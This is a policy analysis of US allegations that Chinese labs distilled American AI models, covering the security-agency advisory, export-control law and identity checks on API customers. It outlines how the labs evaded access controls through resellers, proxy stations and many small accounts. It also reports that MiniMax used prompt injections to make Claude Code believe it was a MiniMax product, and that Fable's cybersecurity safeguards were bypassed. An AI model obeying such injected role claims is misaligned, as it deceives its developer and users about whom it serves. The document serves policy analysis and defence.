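*正听* (2026), a column in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), compared distillation to copying homework, which it said never earns top marks. It cited Lambert, who had praised K3 for ranking second in the world on one broad index of model performance and third on another, and had told observers who credited Chinese success to stolen intellectual property alone that it was time to wake up. The column also quoted Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who argued that Moonshot had designed K3's architecture from scratch.

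Both men make a good case that Chinese companies can do more than copy, but their arguments don't show whether Moonshot used Fable. Architecture determines how a network processes its input, while distilling a closed model changes only the training data.

### Beijing's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). A spokesperson said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amounted to a double standard. The ministry also pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the release of American and Chinese models. It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

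Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, called it the first direct Chinese government response to the charge against Moonshot. The translators noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true only if the models Chinese companies distil are their own or ones they have permission to use.

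The ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models has some basis. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. But K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines didn't need a false account or a transfer station to access it. American officials objected to the training and also to deception and breach of terms, which the ministry did not address.

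### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the fullest official accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They also advised American companies on monitoring accounts, altering suspect answers and sharing intelligence.

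The agencies described several routes to the models: the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, services that offer many models through one connection, and transfer stations. They said Chinese companies had also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developer teams. If one route closed, software moved the requests to another. This software resembles the platform that Kratsios attributed to Moonshot.

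The table below lists the accusations against each company. The Z.AI row is based on *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), which identifies the American models and the period but no specific capability or beneficiary. Z.AI's own models are the GLM series.

| Company | Period | American models | Capabilities sought | Model said to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano", GPT-5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, creative and professional writing, question answering, agentic functions, fine-tuning | R1 and V3 |
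| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 (including its Thinking version), Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 with its Codex and Pro versions, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o) and Kimi K3 (from Fable 5) |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation, combining training methods | Qwen family |
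| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini and Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.2 | Coding and agentic functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | | |

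("Agentic functions" are those a model needs to carry out a task over many steps, using software tools as it goes.)

Besides listing models, the agencies said MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to develop its own software. They also said the company used prompt injections (instructions slipped into the material a model is working on) to try to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Anthropic could presumably check these claims against its records. Using Claude Code to write software is distillation only if MiniMax also trained a model on the results.

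In their entry on Alibaba, the agencies dated the company's distillation to late 2025 and left out the April to June 2026 campaign that Anthropic had described in a letter to lawmakers. They may have had separate evidence for the earlier period, or finished collecting material before Anthropic sent the letter.

### What Beijing "likely" knew

The agencies judged that the companies had acted "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies followed that convention, they allowed a chance of roughly 20 to 45 per cent that the government did not know.

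Accusing Beijing of knowing about the campaigns is also a weaker charge than accusing it of directing them. The House Select Committee had called the campaigns "strategically directed" in April, but the agencies did not go that far. It would have been strange for Beijing to know nothing by then, since Anthropic had published its accusation in February and the State Department had raised the subject with the Chinese government in April. The judgement that Beijing knew matters more for 2024 and 2025, before those public accusations, but the agencies did not say when they thought it had found out.

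The agencies expressed no such doubt about the importance of distillation, which they called the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak, because a large, sophisticated campaign can still contribute only part of a model's ability. Huang spoke of 20 trillion tokens of training data, and ten billion distilled tokens would be 0.05 per cent of that. This small share doesn't show that distillation was unimportant, because post-training data affects a model far more per token than ordinary web text does. The agencies didn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the distilled data, which they would need to do to support their claim.

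Outside analysts tended to disagree. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions on laboratories that commit large-scale fraud, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explained much of Kimi's success.

### Checking the dates

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the twelve American models on their list "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those American models existed.

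But DeepSeek later updated both models and kept the V3 name through 2025. The next table compares each American model with the first version of R1 or V3 that DeepSeek released after it.

| American model | Release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
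| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The table omits "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Either way, at most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original R1.

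Later versions resolve part of the problem. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 for the March update of V3 and Gemini 2.5 for the May update of R1. Sonnet 4 came out only six days before the R1 update, so it is a much less plausible teacher for that update, but DeepSeek could have used it for V3.1 in August. If V3.1 and V3.2 count as V3, every model on the list has a possible student.

The stated period still doesn't fit the list of models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were not released until August 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late for even a generous reading of "mid-2025". The agencies may have combined observations from all of 2025 and given the wrong end date, in which case DeepSeek kept distilling for longer than they said. Or they may have listed some of the models by mistake. Neither explanation clears DeepSeek, but some of these details must be wrong, and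 outsiders have little else with which to judge the advisory.

The dates also affect the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Stan considers this the sharpest line in the advisory, since the figure had led markets to believe a frontier model could be cheap. But the figure applies to the original V3, which came out before nearly all the listed models. Many people misunderstood the number, although DeepSeek had stated in its technical report on V3 that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

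MiniMax's entry has a similar flaw. The company released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro only for a later version, such as M2.1 in December.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone may train another model on its answers, so Moonshot would have broken no terms of use and evaded no regional restriction if it did so. The agencies also listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although Nano Banana is Google's nickname for the same model.

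These oddities may indicate where the list came from. OpenAI can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines, so its account records would not normally show that Moonshot had used GPT-oss-20b. The agencies might have had information from inside Moonshot, such as code or settings from the platform Kratsios described. That would be better evidence than a provider's logs in one respect, because it could show what the company did with the answers. But developers routinely run rival models to compare them with their own, so a list of models in a company's software would not by itself show whether the company used them for testing or for training.

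### The DeepSeek charges beside OpenAI's memo

Much of what the agencies wrote about DeepSeek was familiar by September. OpenAI had alleged disguised requests, automated collection and unauthorized resale in its memo, and had told the House committee about the extraction of reasoning in 2025.

The agencies added four details to those in the quoted parts of OpenAI's memo: the products of three other American developers, a list of skills, a starting date and the names of two DeepSeek models. But they published no account identifiers, request counts or training files in their case against DeepSeek. The only footnote to that case gives the source of the $5.6 million figure.

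The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning, yet their list omits o1 and all its successors in the same series. The omission is hard to explain because o1 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model in late 2024 and would have been the obvious teacher model for R1, whose main attraction was its reasoning. If DeepSeek did extract reasoning from OpenAI in time for R1, as OpenAI told the committee, o1 was the model most likely to have supplied it.

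DeepSeek doesn't look like the main offender in Anthropic's figures either. DW reports that Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges in its February disclosure to Moonshot. Anthropic attributed far more to MiniMax, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI or Google, but neither has published a comparable count.

The agencies listed GPT models among V3's teachers, which contradicts DeepSeek's earlier statement that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI for V3. The agencies' claim carries some weight because they have access to intelligence that companies do not. But they did not say how much of their evidence came from OpenAI and the other American developers. If most of it did, the advisory repeats the companies' allegations with more detail and authority. There is still no public evidence connecting a particular set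 of answers from American models to the training of R1 or V3.

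## Treating model outputs as export-controlled technology

Washington already uses export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI developers. In its April report, the House Select Committee recommended that Congress also define adversarial distillation as a form of controlled technology transfer. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already cover some answers from American models. But they control information according to what it helps someone build or operate, and most of the answers a Chinese laboratory would want for training wouldn't help anyone build or operate anything sensitive.

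### How the regulations apply to an answer

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law behind the regulations, defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". For items on the control list, "required" refers only to the information peculiarly responsible for the performance or features that make an item subject to control.

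Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which the Law Reform Institute published in Just Security before OpenAI's memo, argues that a missile guidance schematic poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked document. The institute tested models from four leading American developers with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's separate rules for military technology. Without jailbreaking, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything from the answers to check them, and its tests covered the ITAR, not the EAR.

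A worked solution to a programming problem is usually much less sensitive. The code is software under the EAR, and the explanation around it might be technology. The sender may need a licence if the program models a nuclear explosion, but a program that sorts a list of names poses little risk. A developer training a coding model mostly wants large numbers of ordinary solutions.

To find out whether an item needs a licence, an exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Software entries have a D and technology entries an E. Items that fall under the EAR but aren't on the list go into a residual category called EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries, including China, without a licence, unless the recipient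 or the intended use is restricted. Ordinary coding solutions would almost certainly be EAR99, if the regulations cover them at all.

BIS enforces no list entry for AI models. A lawyer could argue that a large set of solutions is technology for developing such a model, but there is no controlled performance for which the solutions could be "required." Even if BIS did enforce an entry, no single solution would be peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, so the argument would have to treat the whole collection as one item.

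A company exports technology when it sends it abroad, and also when it releases technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, which is called a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt. The Just Security article on outputs describes a transfer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada but may need one for a South African in the United States. A Chinese engineer in California can ask for a sorting program without raising this problem, because the answer isn't controlled. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, some of whom use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, so the article recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, which include staff screening and detailed logs.

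The same article concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model, since it has the authority to "determine and control" what goes out. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company may still be liable when a user jailbreaks the model.

The EAR also exclude published information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Much of what a model writes repeats public material, but a model can also combine public facts into something nobody had published. A new answer to one customer is not published merely because anyone could have asked the question. But if the customer posts the answer on an open website, it becomes published information, and the EAR generally no longer apply to it.

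### Controls on weights

The policy debate often mixes up four kinds of control. Controls on weights would restrict sending the model itself abroad, controls on outputs would restrict sending its answers, and controls on remote access would restrict using the model over a network, regardless of what it answered. The government can also bar particular users, for example by adding a company to the Entity List or sanctioning it.

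BIS has written a specific export-control list entry only for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which mainly concerned chips but also created ECCN 4E091. That entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the weights had been published. The E in the number means BIS classed weights as technology.

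Shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats the rule as already rescinded. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, more precisely describes 4E091 as established but unenforced after the administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule.

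The control would have done little about distillation even if the administration had kept it, because a company that distils a closed model never receives the weights.

### Remote access and the cloud

BIS has long held that selling access to a computer over the internet is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it reasoned that customers who use software on a remote server don't receive the software or the technology behind it. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy.

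Under the older view, OpenAI exports nothing merely by letting someone in Singapore use its model, but it may export something if the model's answer contains controlled technology. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a law firm post, warns that remote access to controlled technology can itself be an export.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote came a month before OpenAI's memo, so it cannot have been a response to it. The bill's sponsors were worried about rented chips, as was the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators eight days after the memo to close a loophole that lets foreign bad actors use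 advanced chips through the cloud.

The act could also cover models, depending on its final wording. Under the House text, BIS could restrict a foreign person's use of an item over a network if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS thinks the House definition appears to include software services, and therefore models that customers use through an API. Freshfields adds that the definition requires at least negligence about the item's remote use.

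The Senate version is narrower, covering only infrastructure as a service, the rental of basic computing power, and only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) describes it as an extension of existing controls to cloud infrastructure. IAPS wants to add platform services, which let customers train a model without managing the servers. It is also open to including software services if Congress clearly limits how BIS can use that power.

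The Senate had not voted on the act by late July. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The other two, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, also concern hardware. The administration had issued its own rules on remote access to chips and servers in November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). None of these measures, as reported, would require a licence to use an American model through an API.

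### The June order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, before Congress had settled the question, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to two American frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated 12 June that it needed a licence to export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that this included foreign nationals inside the United States and, according to Mayer Brown, it also included Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

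The government issued the order because someone had found a way around the safeguards that limited Fable's use for certain cybersecurity work, such as finding software vulnerabilities, not because of distillation. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

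Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the department's private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department often sends these letters to chip companies about individual Chinese customers. Just Security's article on the Anthropic order called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that he had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

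Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter, and both are open to challenge. Lutnick cited ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technology, but did not name any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. He also cited an EAR provision on the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners. The department treated API access as a release of technology, which is hard to reconcile with the cloud opinions. If it could already control API access this way, Congress would have much less reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

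IAPS is unsure whether the order covered remote use. The letter applied to sending or taking the model out of the country by any means, and typing a question into a model doesn't move it. Anthropic's shutdown shows how the company interpreted the letter, but a court might have disagreed. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. A licence was "no longer required", even for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

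The episode showed that access controls are blunt when a company can't check its users' nationality. The shutdown stopped everyone, including Chinese laboratories, from querying Fable through Anthropic's service.

### Who wants to control outputs

The Select Committee's April recommendation comes closer than any other official proposal to an export control on model outputs, and it goes further than OpenAI's request for norms and best practices. But the committee's definition depends on how someone obtains the answers rather than what they contain, so it would not by itself put any category of answer on the Commerce Control List.

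No BIS rule had adopted the proposal by early December 2026, and the three bills that Scott approved for the defence bill would not do so either. H.R. 8283, as introduced, refers to API access in its definition of a closed model, but it relies on listing and sanctioning the people who extract capabilities. In FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), supporters of tighter export controls also asked for sanctions and other penalties that would make such attacks "cost more than they yield".

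Even the Law Reform Institute, which argued that export law already covers some outputs, prefers other tools against distillation. Its later Just Security article on the April measures recommended putting the responsible laboratories on the Entity List before moving towards financial sanctions. Toner advised Congress to focus on sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, because both would also help against other threats.

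Some of the language used in Washington makes export controls on model outputs seem more widely accepted than they are. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI asked developers to treat model outputs as an "exfiltration surface", according to Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026). That was security advice and created no licence requirement. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* criticizes the White House's April memorandum for ignoring export controls, but it refers to controls on chips. It argues that a laboratory with more chips can run larger distillation campaigns and make better use of what it collects.

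### A million coding solutions

A laboratory in Beijing that wanted a million worked coding solutions from a closed American model could send its programming problems to a reseller in a third country, which would submit them through its own accounts and forward the answers. At 9,000 tokens per exchange, the lower of Lambert's estimates, the total would be 9 billion tokens, more than Epoch AI's estimate for R1's supervised fine-tuning. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, the API charges would be no more than about $450,000.

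This case involves two transfers, an export from the United States to the reseller and a reexport from the reseller to Beijing. Neither would normally need a licence today. The table shows what would happen under each kind of control.

| Control | Who needs a licence | Who would know about the laboratory | Where the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody, because the weights stay on the developer's servers | The reseller | It does not cover the purchase |
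| Outputs | The developer, if the rule covers the reseller's country; the reseller, for sending the answers to Beijing | The reseller; the developer sees only the problems and the account details | The reseller is abroad and can ignore the rule, and each solution looks harmless |
| Remote access | The developer, if the rule covers the reseller, or covers the laboratory as the real user | The reseller; the developer only if it investigates | The laboratory never logs in |
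| Particular users (Entity List) | The developer and the reseller, if the laboratory is listed and the answers count as items under the EAR | The reseller; the developer only if it investigates | An unlisted affiliate can place the order |

BIS would have to choose which countries the output control covers. Requiring a licence to send coding solutions to the reseller's country would affect every honest programmer there. If BIS required one only for China, the American developer could lawfully answer the reseller, and only the reseller would break the law, by sending the answers on to China. BIS can cut a foreign company off from American goods for an illegal reexport, but a reseller whose main asset is a set of accounts can reopen under another name. A developer might also serve the reseller from a data centre outside the United States, and BIS would then have to decide whether an answer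 computed abroad was American technology.

A remote-access control with a negligence standard would put more pressure on the developer. If related accounts submitted a million programming problems at a steady pace, the developer might struggle to argue that it had no reason for suspicion. The laboratory could still argue that it had bought text from a reseller and never used the model.

Adding the laboratory to the Entity List may not stop it from using the model, because the list restricts sending items to a company, and BIS's cloud opinions suggest that using software on someone else's server involves no item. The government has a stronger argument about the code in the model's answers, because code is software and therefore an item, even if it is only EAR99. Blocking sanctions under IEEPA avoid the problem by prohibiting services as well as goods. But all of these controls except the one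 on weights depend on the developer using identity checks to find out who is behind the reseller.

### Objections and replies

Fedasiuk argues that nobody can enforce a ban on distillation because any customer, including a legitimate one, can turn a model's outputs into training data. A customer can also publish the outputs, which generally takes them outside the EAR. Supporters of export controls on outputs can answer that a laboratory wants replies to its own prompts from the newest models, which public collections rarely contain. But a reseller could publish the replies that a laboratory ordered. To prevent that, the government would have to narrow the exclusion for published information, as it has done for some encryption software.

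Narrowing the exclusion would raise free-speech problems. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The government would have a better case for stopping a private bulk sale to a laboratory in Beijing than for stopping an American from posting coding solutions online. It is also unclear how much protection courts would give to model-written text.

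A more basic difficulty is that most training data is harmless. A rule limited to dangerous information would miss ordinary coding solutions, and one broad enough to include them would cover much of what people use these models for. BIS could avoid this problem with an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer intends to do. The EAR already require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items if the exporter knows that they are for certain missile or chipmaking projects. BIS could add the training of advanced models by Chinese laboratories to that list. This looks like the best design for an output control, since it targets the conduct Washington objects to and does not restrict other customers. But the exporter has to know the buyer's purpose, and a laboratory that uses a reseller is probably hiding it.

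BIS could instead require a licence above a set volume, such as 100,000 answers to one customer. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, the laboratory in the example would need around 1,500 accounts, each far below the threshold. A limit of a few hundred answers would cover those accounts, but it would also cover many ordinary programmers.

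American banking law offers a partial answer. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, counting a customer's same-day transactions together, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime. An AI rule could similarly count accounts under common control together. Banks, however, have normally verified their customers' identities before combining their transactions.

American companies would also bear most of the burden. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, according to the Just Security article on outputs, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can fake. The article warns that blanket restrictions would hobble American models while DeepSeek and Moonshot faced no comparable limits. Kimi K3 has increased that risk, because a foreign customer who can't get an answer from Claude may now get a similar one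 from Moonshot. BIS can relax a control when foreign alternatives exist, but it does so item by item, which is a poor fit for a model that can answer questions on almost anything.

The usual reply is a narrower rule. The Law Reform Institute recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, to publish the technical thresholds it is concerned about. Either approach would make it easier for companies to comply with controls on dangerous capabilities, but would do little about distillation, because a short list of sensitive subjects would leave out most of the coding and reasoning examples that Chinese laboratories want.

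## Identity checks on customers of AI APIs

An American developer can't refuse a laboratory in Beijing if it sees only a reseller's account. Banks have a similar problem with money launderers, and know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to find out who is behind an account before they serve it. A KYC rule for AI would require companies that sell access to models to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic already check some customers voluntarily, but a distillation campaign spread over thousands of small accounts can go undetected if each account is checked separately.

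### What a rule would require

Suppose a trading company in Singapore asks an American developer for an API account with a high usage limit. The developer would collect the company's name, address, payment details and contact information. These could be false, so the developer would then check them against a source the applicant doesn't control, such as Singapore's company register, and confirm that the person applying matches their passport.

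A real company may still be a front, so the developer would have to find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The developer would then check their names and the company's against government lists, such as the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. This screening produces false alarms because many people share the most common Chinese names when these are written in Latin letters. It also misses any laboratory that the government hasn't listed.

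Once the account was open, the developer would monitor it for use that didn't fit the customer's business, such as a trading company sending 50,000 geometry problems a week. The developer would also keep records so that investigators could trace an account after it closed, and would report suspicious customers to the government, as banks do.

American models also reach customers through cloud platforms and resellers. A platform that hosts a model holds the customer's contract and payment details, so the model's developer may know very little about that customer. In a resale, only the reseller deals with the final user. A rule that covered only developers would therefore check only their direct customers. A better rule would require developers and platforms to verify their own customers and to sell only to resellers that do the same.

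### The 2024 cloud proposal

The US government has already drafted most of a system for checking the identities of cloud computing customers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes these checks for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service. President Trump ordered them in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added requirements concerning foreign resellers and AI training.

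Under the proposal, a provider would collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. It would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The department defined a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. Providers could choose their own methods, as long as these supported a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The department left out national identification numbers, which it thought would be unduly burdensome to verify.

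Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. Every year they would certify that their program complied and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. They would also tell the department when a foreign customer used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

American resellers would have the same duties as the original provider, though they could adopt its program instead of writing their own. A provider could work with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent program. If the provider received evidence that the reseller wasn't running one, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

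The proposal probably wouldn't cover ordinary API access to a model. It applies to services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Someone who rents a server can do that, but someone who sends prompts to Claude is using software that Anthropic chose. The proposal could still affect distillation indirectly, because a transfer station needs servers and the department counted proxy services as infrastructure. The station's operators could avoid the rule by renting servers from a company outside the United States.

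AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry is based on a copy from March 2025, so it may not reflect later changes. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the provisions on foreign resellers and AI training. He left in place his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks.

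### Proposals in 2026

The most direct argument for extending these duties comes from VOVE ID, which sells identity checks and would profit from the change. Its *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that the cloud rule could extend KYC obligations to language-model APIs. The proposal's definition of infrastructure gives that reading little support, so Commerce would probably have to rewrite the definition first.

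Officials focused on other measures, including information sharing and sanctions. Just Security's account of NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283 does not mention a requirement in either to verify API customers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to monitor accounts, but their three immediate recommendations did not include identity checks.

However, sanctions could have much the same effect as a KYC rule, because a company that must not deal with a listed laboratory needs some way to recognize it. Just Security expects that adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List would impose "meaningful screening and diligence burdens" on cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms. H.R. 8283 would also let officials list certain majority-owned affiliates, so companies would have to check who owns their customers as well as their customers' names. Each company would have to decide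 how much checking was enough and might be penalized if it misjudged, so some might prefer a rule that specified the checks required.

### What the developers check now

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the oldest checks and the ones most specific to its API. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* states that customers must verify a phone number to create their first API key, but not to use ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI announced another check for organizations that want its most advanced models. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, someone at the organization must provide a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days.

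Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that OpenAI's identity check would block developers from barred countries and tie each developer to one client. But ten months after introducing the check, OpenAI was still complaining in its memo to Congress about disguised access and unauthorized resellers. The check evidently didn't end the problem, although it may have made access more expensive.

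In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. In April it began asking some consumers for a government document and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also describes checks on organizations. The organization must give its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying shows an identity document. Anthropic doesn't list beneficial owners among the information it asks for.

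It is unclear how many API customers go through these checks. Anthropic says they apply to "a few use cases". A short blog post, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), reports that the company's July policy changes on identity checks don't apply to corporate clients or API users. Anthropic may therefore ask a hobbyist for a selfie but not ask a company with a much larger account.

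Google has been changing how it identifies the software that calls its models. *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, by the cloud consultancy DoiT, explains that Google's older API keys showed which project to bill but not who was making the call. Each new key belongs to a service account, an identity that a customer creates for a piece of software. This helps Google limit what a stolen key can do, but it doesn't prove who the customer is. Google does seem to check some people's identities. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, a user on its developer forum asked whether an unfinished check was causing requests to fail.

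### What 670 exchanges per account means

Anthropic's February figures show why it isn't enough to look for very active accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is modest, but the campaigns differed widely. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and wrote that the company had used only "hundreds" of accounts, which is shown in the table as a range of 100 to 999. The table's last row uses figures from Anthropic's later letter to lawmakers about operators linked to Alibaba.

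| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Moonshot alone | 3.4 million | 100 to 999 | 3,400 to 34,000 |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax | 13.15 million | 23,000 to 23,900 | 550 to 570 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |

Almost all of the third row is MiniMax, since Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, or one per cent of the total.

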